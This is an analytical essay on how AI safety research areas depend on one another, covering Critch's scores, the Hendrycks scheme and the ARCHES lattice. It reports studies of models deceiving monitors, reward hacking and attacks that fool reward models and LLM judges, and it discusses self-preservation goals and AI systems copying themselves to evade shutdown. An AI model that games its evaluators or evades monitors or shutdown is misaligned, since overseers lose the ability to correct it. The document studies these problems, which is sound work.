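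| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness in ML | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability in ML | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

The table scores each area separately, but Critch's explanations of the scores often connect them. Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness because people could use its results for good or ill. He thinks the results are probably beneficial when researchers apply them to interpretability, fairness, social choice or accountability, but is less sure when they use them to speed up AI in general. The value of work on agent foundations therefore depends partly on whether anyone in those four fields uses it.

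Critch gives robustness 1 for helpfulness, mainly because he expects companies to use the results to release products sooner. He gives it 4 for educational value, mainly because it could help people apply agent foundations to a whole society. He imagines an operation, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, that happens a million times. To be 55% sure that none ends in catastrophe, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. Agent foundations can supply part of this assurance, but people also need robustness research to know whether an operation that was safe in 1,000 controlled trials will stay safe as conditions change.

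Critch's strongest claim about need is that research in computational social choice "will be necessary" to meet public demands that AI stay beneficial and under human control. He also thinks the younger fields of fairness and interpretability have a lot to learn from it. A dependency graph would show both links as arrows, one for a prerequisite and the other for help. In the table, social choice gets 7 for helpfulness and interpretability gets 8.

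### The 2022 table of importance, neglectedness and tractability

The 2022 forum post by Hendrycks and his co-author rates twelve areas from one to three dots on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance measures how much work on an area could reduce existential risk, and tractability measures how readily researchers could make progress. Neglectedness depends mostly on how many people work on the area, whereas Critch's neglect score depends on how much progress is missing.

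| Group | Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty, including calibration | 2 | 1 | 2 |
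| Monitoring | Backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Better decisions by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperation between AI systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Hendrycks and his co-author don't combine the dots into a single score. Multiplying them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their survey's averages, would put cyberdefence in a tie for first with power aversion, honest AI and moral decision-making, at 18, and transparency last, at 3.

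The post argues that cyberdefence matters because aligning AI systems will achieve very little if people or other AI systems can hack them and make them misaligned. On this argument, alignment and security are both necessary, like the subproblems in the first row of the arithmetic. Yet the post gives all four alignment areas three dots for importance and cyberdefence two, because reckless actors might build powerful systems of their own anyway. That possibility suggests security would not be sufficient, but security could still be necessary.

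The post gives adversarial robustness its top rating of three dots on the grounds that it is necessary. Safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, requires high reliability, which in turn requires work on adversarial robustness. Anomaly detection also gets three dots, but because it bears on many other problems. The dots alone don't show that one area is rated highly as a prerequisite and the other because it helps with other problems.

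Hendrycks and his co-author decline to argue that any one area matters most, "for reasons of diversification", and recommend a portfolio. An investor diversifies because some holdings will probably fail and others can make up the loss. Diversification suits areas that could each reduce the risk without the others, but a plan that needs both alignment and security fails if either does. If cyberdefence began to look unpromising, a funder who saw it as one of twelve holdings might cut its budget, while a funder who accepted the argument about hacking would have a reason to increase it.

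## Dependencies stated in the text of the category schemes

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* states dependencies among its four groups of problems in the text, but not in the headings. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call the four problems "interconnected and interdependent". Their one example there is anomaly detection, which helps people notice proxy gaming and suspicious network activity, and can trigger a fail-safe when something unexpected happens. The other links are scattered through the earlier chapters, usually as a sentence or two in a passage on why a topic matters or what researchers could do about it.

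### Links in the robustness and monitoring chapters

Organisations may use neural networks to detect intruders or malware, but the chapter on robustness warns that if adversaries can "deceive and bypass detectors, the systems will fail". Malware doesn't have to resemble any particular piece of harmless software to succeed; the detector only has to miss it. Detectors therefore need to be robust when deployed, because one that does well on test data may stop working once somebody has a reason to evade it. According to the chapter on monitoring, such attempts are likely because people who misuse AI systems have an incentive to try unfamiliar methods, which are harder to detect, and may use ML themselves to evade detection.

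Monitoring can also help robustness. At the end of the robustness chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers who study unusual inputs "could also try detecting adversarial anomalies" or giving them low confidence. Detecting anomalies and expressing the right amount of confidence are both monitoring topics. A detector that flags a strange input protects the model that would otherwise have acted on it.

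Some links stay inside one group. For example, human monitors "can more effectively monitor models" that honestly report what they hold to be true, and the paper lists honesty under monitoring. When Hendrycks moved honesty to alignment in 2022, this link became an arrow from alignment to monitoring, although neither task had changed. A graph of the groups will therefore have different arrows for different versions of the scheme.

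Removing a dangerous capability from a model, which is also a monitoring topic, relies on detection twice. Developers have to find the capability before they can remove it, and afterward they have to check that it is gone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the attempt may have removed it only partly or merely hidden it.

### Links in the alignment and systemic safety chapters

The alignment chapter connects the problem of specifying goals with that of pursuing them. Systems must first learn what people value and then act on that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the second step doesn't follow from the first, since sociopaths can know what is moral without acting on it.

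The paper makes its firmest demand in the passage on gaming. Stand-ins for human goals "must become more robust to optimizers" because an agent trained against a learned score has an incentive to find the scorer's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to ensure that learned reward functions resist attack and to test them regularly for loopholes. They use milder words for monitoring, writing that anomaly detectors "could help" spot a model that deceives the people who approve its work and help people decide when to stop an agent. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author dropped proxy gaming as a separate area because it depended so strongly on robustness.

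The alignment chapter refers readers back to monitoring methods for finding hidden functions when it discusses unintended goals, such as an agent's wish to preserve itself. The monitoring chapter implies that monitoring also depends on alignment. A model that learns to maximise people's approval may learn to deceive them, and if it is also good at planning, it "could be skilled at obscuring their deception from monitors". Better alignment would make such a model easier to monitor.

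On systemic safety, Hendrycks and colleagues write that ML systems are "more likely to fail or be misdirected" in an insecure or turbulent setting. An attacker could take control of an autonomous system through a flaw in ordinary software, and a system that its owners can't safely release needs secure computers to run on. Poor decisions can also make a dependable technology more dangerous, as misunderstanding and political turbulence did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. ML can in turn help network defenders detect intruders and disguised malicious code, but this requires good detectors that attackers can't easily fool.

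### The graph of the four groups

These passages supply nine of the twelve possible arrows between the four groups:

| From | To | Reason in the paper | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Monitoring | Adversaries can bypass detectors | Deployment need |
| Robustness | Alignment | Stand-ins for human goals "must" withstand optimisation | Prerequisite |
| Robustness | Systemic safety | Intruders and malware can bypass the networks that look for them | Deployment need |
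| Monitoring | Robustness | Detectors can flag adversarial inputs | Help |
| Monitoring | Alignment | Detectors can reveal deception and unintended goals | Help |
| Monitoring | Systemic safety | Anomaly detection can reveal cyberattacks | Help |
| Alignment | Monitoring | Deceptive models may hide from monitors (implied) | Help |
| Systemic safety | Robustness | Systems fail more often in an insecure setting | Help |
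| Systemic safety | Alignment | Attackers can misdirect a system through ordinary software | Deployment need |

The labels in the last column are based on verbs such as "must" and "could help", which Hendrycks and colleagues may not have chosen with a graph in mind. The missing arrows are alignment to robustness, alignment to systemic safety, and systemic safety to monitoring. The last would be easy to add, since a monitor runs on a computer that somebody could hack.

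The nine arrows contain several cycles. Alignment helps monitoring, monitoring helps robustness, and alignment needs robustness. Arrows also run both ways between robustness and systemic safety. The four groups therefore have no topological order, so a funder can't tell from the graph where to begin.

The graph has no cycles if only the prerequisite and the deployment needs are kept. Robustness then comes first, systemic safety comes before alignment, and monitoring can go anywhere after robustness. But a deployment need delays a system's release, not the research on it, so only the arrow from robustness to alignment could make researchers wait. Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend such an order and write that safety requires research on all four problems.

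They illustrate this with a drawing of Swiss cheese, whose slices stand for the layers of protection in "defense in depth". They call the drawing highly simplified, and it omits the dependencies shown by the arrows out of robustness. An agent that has learned to fool neural networks might exploit the same weakness to get past both the reward model and the detector, so that the holes in two slices line up.

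### The cycle between robustness and monitoring

If robustness and monitoring were strict prerequisites for each other, nobody could solve either. The two arrows usually concern different models, though. Suppose a hospital has one network that reads scans and another that flags scans unlike those the first network learned from. The warning about bypassed detectors applies to the second network, which an attacker must not be able to fool. The suggestion about adversarial anomalies is to use the second network to protect the first. Written out in this way, the dependency is a line:

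```
robust detector ──► detection of strange scans ──► protection for the scan reader
```

Separating monitoring during training from monitoring in use also removes the longer cycle through alignment. A detector that screens unusual answers during training can protect the reward model, a reliable reward model can make the agent less deceptive, and a less deceptive agent is easier for people to monitor in use. Engineers can therefore start with the detector.

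Protecting every detector with another detector is circular, because each new detector can fail in the same way. Eventually engineers need a model that is robust for another reason, such as training on examples of attacks or a proof that small changes to an input can't alter the result. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on detectors with certified robustness among their references on detecting adversarial anomalies. Even an imperfect detector has some value, because the attacker must then find an input that fools both the detector and the model it protects.

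### Tests of the arrow from robustness to alignment

DeepMind researchers had described the danger to reward models before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learned rewards as a general approach to alignment and named the reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one possible source of reward gaming. They also reproduced an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's ratings of the agent's play kept rising while the real game score fell sharply. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct loopholes as the agent finds them.

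FAR AI, a research non-profit, generalized the argument in 2023 in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many alignment methods train one system against another's judgement. If the judging system stays vulnerable to attack, the system being trained has an incentive to exploit it. Experiments on language models have since tested parts of this argument.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack reward models by finding answers that they overrate. The attacker earned points for answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. It got a fixed penalty unless the target scored its answer above the average for an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt.

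In one experiment, a large reward model served as the "gold" standard that defined which answers were good, and the target was a smaller reward model that had learned from its preferences. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but the gold model didn't. A stricter test required the target to score the answer above average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The researchers compared their attacker with four other sources of bad answers on 128 prompts. Two of the four never succeeded, and the table gives the results for the rest:

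| Source of the answers | Success on test prompts | Success on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to attack | 100% | 100% |
| Existing attack that swaps words for synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Language model trained normally, but for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |

The attacker also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

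Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attacker's answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could be trained against the improved reward models for three times as many steps as against conventional ones without reward hacking, and the resulting models were better. This is the most direct evidence for the arrow, because the researchers changed the reward model's robustness and measured the effect on the training that relied on it.

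Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes tests of judges that compare an answer with a reference answer, a method developers use to reward models for correct reasoning. The researchers gave the judges ten responses with no content, such as the single word "Solution", on five sets of reasoning problems. Some judges accepted them as correct up to 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a judge on cut-off answers marked as wrong, and its error rate on these responses was close to zero. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, a model in training can discover these tricks by itself and end up writing little more than the opening words of an argument.

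Fixing one weakness doesn't necessarily fix the next. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models and models that rank search results. For a reward model, they edited an answer that people had rejected until it outscored the answer people had chosen. They allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 versions in each, because a smaller search could make a model look more robust than it was. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and checked whether the score rose.

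Training a reward model against one kind of attack often failed to protect it from others. For example, training against changed words did little to protect it from inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues got better results by combining several kinds of training. Most of these penalised the model for scoring a tampered text higher than the original, while another trained it to score answers correctly after small changes to the numbers that represent their words. Language models trained with the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking and were better aligned. Anyone who draws an arrow from "robustness" to "alignment" therefore needs to specify which attacks the reward model must resist, and nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent might exploit it.

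These experiments support the arrow but not the label "prerequisite". Bukharin and colleagues call training with reward models very successful, citing GPT-4 and Llama 3, even though the researchers could fool leading reward models most of the time. One likely reason is that developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point, which limits its search for loopholes. In their own table, normal training that ran too long produced far fewer successful attacks than a model trained to attack, which fits this explanation. A weak reward model seems to limit how hard developers can push the training before higher scores stop meaning better answers.

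This evidence suggests that robustness helps more as optimisation gets stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right to write "must" about agents that search for loopholes much harder than current training allows. Tripling the number of useful steps doesn't settle that, because a more capable agent might find loopholes in a few steps that a weaker one misses in many. The experiments also measure how well a reward model agrees with a gold model or a panel of judges, so they can't show whether that standard was the right one.

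### What tests and proofs need from a specification

Neither the passage Vika quoted in 2018 nor CSET's definitions state how specification, robustness and assurance are related. DeepMind's later work on verification makes the relations clearer. In 2019, DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. Mathematically, a specification is a relation that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. For example, an image's label must stay the same if its pixels change by less than a set amount.

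The researchers describe three tasks: testing whether a model meets a specification, training it to do so, and proving that it does. They treat resistance to small changes in an image as one specification among several. Others might forbid catastrophic failures or require predictions to obey the laws of physics. All three tasks need a written specification, so the dependency graph has one arrow from specification to robustness and another from specification to assurance.

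A test searches for an input that breaks the specification, but it can miss one that exists. Many image classifiers that seemed robust against weak attacks got almost nothing right against strong ones. A proof covers every allowed input, but the proof method may be too crude to verify a network that meets the specification. One such method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input can take and works out the range of possible values at each layer of the network.

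If a network makes two copies of an input x between 0.9 and 1.1 and subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. The method treats the copies separately, so it can only conclude that the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the specification requires an output between −0.1 and 0.1, the network meets it, but the method can't prove this. DeepMind describes a more precise method. It can also fail to prove a true property, but anything it does prove is certain.

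In the 2018 scheme, "specification" means the research problem of how to state what people want, while in verification it means a particular statement, which may be wrong. Researchers can prove that a system meets a bad specification, so they don't need to solve the problem of stating goals before they can produce a proof, but the proof's usefulness depends on how well the goals are stated. In the 2018 paper on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues suggest that a separate model could learn the specification from people, and that a proof would then be only as useful as the learned specification is accurate. If engineers trained an agent to be easier to verify against that specification, the agent might exploit loopholes in it, much as it might exploit a reward model.

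Robustness also helps specification, because a reward model that adversarial inputs can fool misrepresents what people want. Assurance helps specification too, because people who watch an agent can notice that it is gaming its reward and correct the reward model. Testing against strong enough attacks provides evidence of robustness.

| From | To | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Robustness | Input: what the system must keep doing in the worst case |
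| Specification | Assurance | Input: what tests and proofs check |
| Robustness | Specification | Help: a learned reward stays accurate under attack |
| Assurance | Specification | Help: people find and correct errors in the reward |
| Assurance | Robustness | Evidence: strong attacks expose failures |

Specification and assurance depend on each other, but people can still work on both by writing a rough specification, testing a system against it, and revising the specification when the system does something they dislike.

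Vishal Maini, who helped devise the 2018 scheme, also co-wrote the paper on reward modelling, which records links differently, in a figure. The figure lists five challenges, such as reward hacking and the amount of feedback people must provide, beside ten approaches, and marks which challenges each approach is meant to address. Adversarial training, for example, is meant to help with three of them: reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, and the gap between a correct reward and what the agent actually does. Five of the figure's 22 links lead to reward hacking, but the figure doesn't show whether one of those five approaches would be enough or whether developers need them all.

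### Finding trouble without a full specification

One could object that monitoring doesn't need a specification. A detector can learn what a system's inputs or behaviour normally look like and flag deviations, without anyone defining good behaviour. A detector trained on boats racing properly around the gridworld track would flag one that stepped back and forth on a single tile. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, needed their hidden function to measure this failure.

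Unusual behaviour isn't always bad. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favour. The 2018 paper on reward modelling uses this move to explain that reward hacking is hard to prevent because a loophole and a creative solution can both look strange. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors to help sort anomalies into harmless nuisances and possible hazards, because operators who get too many false alarms stop paying attention. That sorting requires some standard of harm, even if it is only an operator's judgement.

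A partial standard can be enough for a useful test. Tamber and colleagues could test whether an unrelated sentence raised an answer's score without defining a good answer. Their rule that it shouldn't relates inputs to outputs, so it is a specification in DeepMind's sense, though a very small one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest catching dishonest models by their inconsistency. A model that gives contradictory answers can't have been asserting only what it believes, and the tester doesn't need to know which answer is true. Such checks miss a model that is consistently wrong.

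Bukharin and colleagues tested a warning sign of this kind. They trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds and checked whether disagreement between them predicted a bad answer, as judged by the gold model. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so the signal was almost useless. On answers from the trained attacker it was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant a worse answer. The second figure may partly reflect the attacker's design, since it was trained to find answers that the second reward model rated badly. Disagreement could therefore reveal extreme cases without any definition of a good answer, but the researchers needed the gold model's scores to discover that it failed on ordinary ones.

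## The ARCHES lattice of research areas

The arrows between the four groups in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* form cycles. Critch and Krueger avoid cycles in ARCHES by arranging research areas in two short orderings and combining them.

ARCHES arranges its 29 research directions in a lattice to make it easier to trace discovery flow-through, which is Critch and Krueger's term for progress in one research area helping research in another. They call the task of tracing these effects "daunting". Any two directions might affect each other, which makes 406 pairs to consider.

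### From one person and one system to many of each

The first ordering concerns delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. Each category's name gives the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. Single/single delegation involves one stakeholder and one system, single/multi involves one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single involves several stakeholders and one system, and multi/multi involves several of each.

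An institution counts as a single stakeholder if its members agree closely enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, though Critch and Krueger leave open when that is the case. A project can therefore change type without any change to its technology, for example when a company's founders come to disagree about what its AI system should do. Critch and Krueger count AI programs as several systems if each passes a lot of information around internally but exchanges relatively little with the others.

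Most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concerned single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger think this focus is too narrow, because a powerful system that serves one person well is unlikely to stay in that situation. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a financial reason to sell copies, and other research groups will try to build their own versions.

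They expect research on single/single delegation to improve people's understanding of both single/multi and multi/single delegation. Research on those two should in turn improve understanding of multi/multi delegation. Single/multi and multi/single have no order between them:

```
                 ┌──► single/multi ──┐
single/single ───┤                   ├──► multi/multi
                 └──► multi/single ──┘
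```

### From understanding a system to stopping it

The second ordering concerns three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell the system what to do, whether through code, training data or a typed request. Control is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when the usual ways of understanding and instructing the system have failed.

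Critch and Krueger treat unplugging a machine as control because it overrides anything anyone has typed or said to the machine. One could also call it an instruction carried out through the laws of physics.

ARCHES illustrates the three abilities with a chief executive, Alice, who delegates work to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do. She also has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. Even if Bob wants to do what she asks, he may badly misinterpret it, so she needs to be able to cut off his access to the company's computers and buildings. She can also fire him, after which his colleagues will usually stop going along with his plans.

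Comprehension should help with instruction, and both should help with control. Combining these three abilities with the four types of delegation gives 12 research areas, or cells. In the table, Alice and Bob fill the first row, and the other rows adapt comparisons that Critch and Krueger make elsewhere in ARCHES:

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | Alice learns how Bob works | Alice explains her wishes to Bob | Alice revokes Bob's access or fires him |
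| Single/multi | Managers summarise the work of thousands of employees for one chief executive | A subsidiary, and any company it sets up, keeps serving the parent company's purpose | A hospital makes sure that its doctors don't all take the same day off |
| Multi/single | Reviewers discuss an employee's performance in private | Directors who disagree about priorities accept one plan that meets some of everyone's concerns | One strong objection on a hiring committee is usually enough to reject a candidate |
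| Multi/multi | Regulators step in once a farm passes a certain size | An employee turns down a deal that would cheat the other side's company | An outsider can't get an employee to misuse the company's bank account by drugging him |

### Counting the arrows

Each arrow in the combined lattice leads from a cell to a nearest neighbour in one of the two orderings. The delegation ordering has four arrows, each appearing once for each of the three abilities, which makes 12. The ability ordering has two arrows, each appearing once for each of the four types of delegation, which makes eight. The lattice therefore has 20 arrows.

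Following several arrows in a row ranks more pairs. One cell comes before another if it is no later in either ordering and earlier in at least one. The delegation ordering has nine pairs of types in which the second type is the same as the first or later, and the ability ordering has six. Multiplying these gives 54 combinations, 12 of which pair a cell with itself. The lattice therefore ranks 42 of the 66 possible pairs of its 12 cells and leaves 24 unranked. These counts are computed from the two orderings as the text of ARCHES describes them.

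The lattice doesn't rank single/single control against single/multi comprehension, because the first involves fewer AI systems but comprehension comes before control. A similar pair in a company would be being able to fire one employee and understanding a workforce of thousands.

The arrows never form a cycle, because each one leads to more people, more systems or a later ability. The cells can therefore be topologically ordered, in 2,452 ways, compared with six for the household's four tasks. Every order starts with single/single comprehension and ends with multi/multi control. Someone could work through all three single/single cells before turning to several systems, as the chapters of ARCHES do, or study comprehension for every type of delegation before starting on instruction.

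The arrangement, in which each cell should help its successors, is also a lattice in the mathematical sense, since any two cells have a nearest common successor and a nearest common predecessor. For example, neither single/multi instruction nor multi/single comprehension precedes the other, but their nearest common successor is multi/multi instruction and their nearest common predecessor is single/single comprehension.

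### Help, not need

Critch and Krueger expect research on comprehension to "benefit but not subsume" research on instruction, and research on both to do the same for control. An arrow therefore means that work in one area helps with the next, but neither replaces it nor has to come first.

The definition of control supports this reading. People need control most when they have failed to understand or instruct a system, so control can't strictly require success at either. Alice can fire Bob without knowing how he works, though understanding him might help her notice sooner that she should, or work out which company passwords he has.

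Critch and Krueger use "benefit but not subsume" only for the ordering of abilities. For the types of delegation, they write of a better understanding, and the amount of work left over varies from cell to cell. They think methods for helping one person understand an AI system can easily help many people understand the same system, so multi/single comprehension has few problems of its own. The lattice has the same kind of arrow for instructing several AI systems, but this takes more than instructing each one separately, because without coordination the systems may interfere with one another's work.

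The arrows also connect whole research areas, so an arrow doesn't mean that every direction in one cell will help every direction in the next. Direction 21, under multi/single comprehension, would keep a committee's discussions private from the AI system it oversees. Direction 22, under multi/single instruction, would have the system model those discussions. An arrow runs from comprehension to instruction, although Critch and Krueger describe the two aims as in some sense opposite.

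One sentence in ARCHES does use wording that implies strict necessity. Critch and Krueger write that alignment, which they treat there as a single/single problem, "may be viewed as the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society. They add that if people can't solve alignment, more complex interactions are very unlikely to go well.

In that sentence, however, alignment is required for a safe outcome for society, not for research on several people or several systems, so it is closer to a deployment need. Critch and Krueger also think it wise to work on multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs the solutions, and researchers could hardly do that if they had to solve alignment first. A reader who takes the 20 arrows for prerequisites would conclude that most of the report's second half has to wait, contrary to what Critch and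 Krueger recommend.

ARCHES doesn't rank its research directions, so the lattice doesn't show which cell deserves the most effort. Single/single comprehension leads to all 11 other cells, which is a reason to fund it, but the lattice doesn't show how much each of those cells would benefit, how many people already work on single/single comprehension or how much more work it needs. An early position in the lattice doesn't guarantee a high rating either. In his 2020 scores, Critch rated interpretability far more helpful than learning human preferences, although ARCHES places both under single/single delegation.

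### The earliest-cell rule

Many directions could help in more than one cell. Critch and Krueger discuss such a direction only under the earliest relevant cell and leave readers to infer its later uses from the lattice. This is how the 29 directions are distributed:

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| Single/multi | 13–16 | 17–20 | None |
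| Multi/single | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Multi/multi | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

The first row has 12 directions and the last has four, partly because of the rule. Transparency, for example, is Direction 1, but people who oversee many AI systems will want to understand each of them too. The counts therefore measure how much new material each cell adds, not how much of the research in ARCHES bears on it. A reader interested in multi/multi delegation who read only the last four directions would miss most of what might help.

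The rule saves repetition, but it only works if one of the relevant cells comes before all the others. It can fail, as with Direction 12, which concerns the behaviour that people and AI systems settle into when they can see into each other's reasoning. Critch and Krueger compare this to Alice reading Bob's body language so well that she notices when he starts planning to deceive her, which gives Bob a reason to change how he thinks as well as what he does.

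Computer programs can be open to each other in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Classical game theory assumes that the players' thoughts are private. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code, then before deciding, each can try to prove that the other will cooperate. Critch and Krueger cite a result by Critch that such programs can cooperate in cases where programs that can't read each other cannot.

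ARCHES places Direction 12 under single/single control and suggests starting with the simplest case, one person and one fairly transparent AI system. It also names two later uses for the work. The first is in Direction 17, under single/multi instruction, where people and AI systems work in a hierarchy and an overseeing system may be able to read the code of the systems below it. The second is in Direction 29, under multi/multi control, which looks for stable arrangements in which nobody has a reason to replace people with AI systems.

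Direction 12 is in the single/single control cell, so a reader who infers its uses from its position would look at the cells that come after that one. These are the other three control cells, which include Direction 29. They don't include Direction 17, which is in single/multi instruction, because instruction comes before control. The lattice doesn't rank single/single control and single/multi instruction against each other, so neither is the earliest cell to which Direction 12 is relevant.

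Their nearest common predecessor is single/single instruction. If Direction 12 were listed there, the lattice would imply both uses, but the direction isn't mainly about telling a system what to do. Critch and Krueger mention the link to Direction 17 in the text, but readers can't work it out from the lattice.

### The cell without a direction

Single/multi control is the only cell with no numbered direction. In their section on this cell, Critch and Krueger explain that they identify problems there but no research directions that people could act on.

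ARCHES expects its three single/single directions on safe shutdown, accepting correction and deferring to people to have counterparts for groups of AI systems. These counterparts raise new questions. For example, if a system can send a copy of its code to another system just before somebody switches it off, it isn't clear what shutting it down would mean.

Critch and Krueger describe two ways in which safe shutdown methods for single systems could fail for a group. First, shutting down all the systems at once may be unsafe, just as a hospital can cope with the absence of one doctor but not of all its doctors. Second, some systems may fail to stop, and their normal actions may become dangerous without the others. For example, taking off is normally safe for a pilot but would be very dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world were on strike, so a procedure that stops the controllers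 from working must also stop the pilots from flying.

The closest existing work Critch and Krueger find is in the management of computer networks. Engineers have patented methods for sending an emergency shutdown signal to a faulty device, for taking a node out of a network gracefully, and for letting a job shut down the computer it runs on if that computer malfunctions. These methods seem to rely on components that follow fixed rules, whereas AI systems may follow learned rules. Most of the literature consists of patents, which usually contain enough detail to settle ownership disputes but aren't written to teach other researchers. Critch and Krueger see room for academic work here, but apart from applying single-system methods to each system in turn, they leave readers to find concrete next steps.

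The gap is visible because each direction has a place in two orderings, so a combination can be missing. A plain numbered list would hide it, because Direction 21 would follow Direction 20. A table with the same rows and columns would show the same empty box without any arrows, and it would still be a category scheme if nobody claimed that one row or column helps another.

The arrows do show which research might help to fill the gap. Five cells come before single/multi control, and together they contain 20 of the 29 directions, so a researcher starting on it would have plenty to draw on. Only multi/multi control comes after it. A table without arrows would give no reason to look for help in one cell rather than another. But the arrows are only as reliable as the expectation behind them, and Critch and Krueger themselves think that methods for controlling one system are unlikely to be entirely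 sufficient for several.

The same two orderings can reveal gaps in other agendas. Critch and Krueger compare ARCHES with five agendas published from 2014 to 2018 and find that four of them don't directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. Sorting the directions in these four agendas into the 12 cells would leave the multi/single and multi/multi rows largely empty. An empty row is weaker evidence of an oversight than an empty cell, because an agenda may leave out a subject on purpose. For example, one of the four, a 2018 paper on reward modelling that Krueger co-wrote, set out to align an agent with its user's intentions.

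### How readers responded

The few published responses from 2020 mostly concern the vocabulary and categories in ARCHES. Lucas Perry's podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, does give some time to the arrows. Its chapter on flow-through effects lasts about seven minutes, compared with about five for comprehension, instruction and control, and just over one for the four types of delegation.

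*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), an essay prompted by the interview, opens by praising three of Critch's distinctions: between existential safety and safety in general, between delegation and alignment, and between "prepotent" AI and AI that is generally intelligent or superintelligent. Prepotent AI is Critch and Krueger's term for AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop. The essay presents these distinctions as making the risks easier to analyse.

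Critch and Krueger organised ARCHES around delegation rather than alignment. They explain that it is fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with several people who disagree. With several systems, "aligned" could mean that each one serves its own stakeholders or that the group as a whole does. "Alignment" would therefore have become vaguer at each step of the lattice, whereas "delegation" means the same thing in all 12 cells.

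On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, a link post titled *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* mentioned "potential synergies" between the directions. The person who summarized ARCHES for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, commented there that the summary left out the directions because they would have made it too long. The commenter also thought that the introduction and the categories were more important on average. A newsletter subscriber would probably have had to open ARCHES itself to learn that one of its cells has no direction.

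## When progress on one problem harms another

Each of the 20 arrows in the ARCHES lattice means that work on one problem helps with another. But work on one problem can also make another worse, and neither the lattice nor a category list shows where this might happen. Critch and Krueger discuss such cases in a short passage on side effects for each research direction, and draw one of them in a separate diagram.

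One problem can harm another in two ways:

| Relation | What "A harms B" means | What happens if work on A stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through research | Work on A makes B harder to solve, or spoils something that work on B uses | Researchers on B keep what they had |
| Harm through deployment | People put the results of A into use, which makes it more dangerous that B is unsolved | Researchers on B get more time |

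Progress on one problem can harm another through deployment or through research. Harm through deployment leaves the other problem no harder to solve but makes failing to solve it more dangerous, as a faster engine makes poor brakes more dangerous once the car is on the road. Harm through research makes the other problem itself harder. For example, if the route of a driving test is published, learners practise only that route, and the examiner can no longer tell who can drive.

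Competition for money and staff doesn't count as harm here. Funding one project leaves less money for others, so counting it would put an arrow marking harm between every pair of problems.

### From one breakthrough to many systems

The separate diagram concerns a breakthrough in single/single delegation, where one AI system serves one stakeholder, at a time when people still understand multi/multi delegation poorly. Critch and Krueger argue as follows:

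1. The breakthrough leads developers to release several AI systems, each for a different stakeholder.
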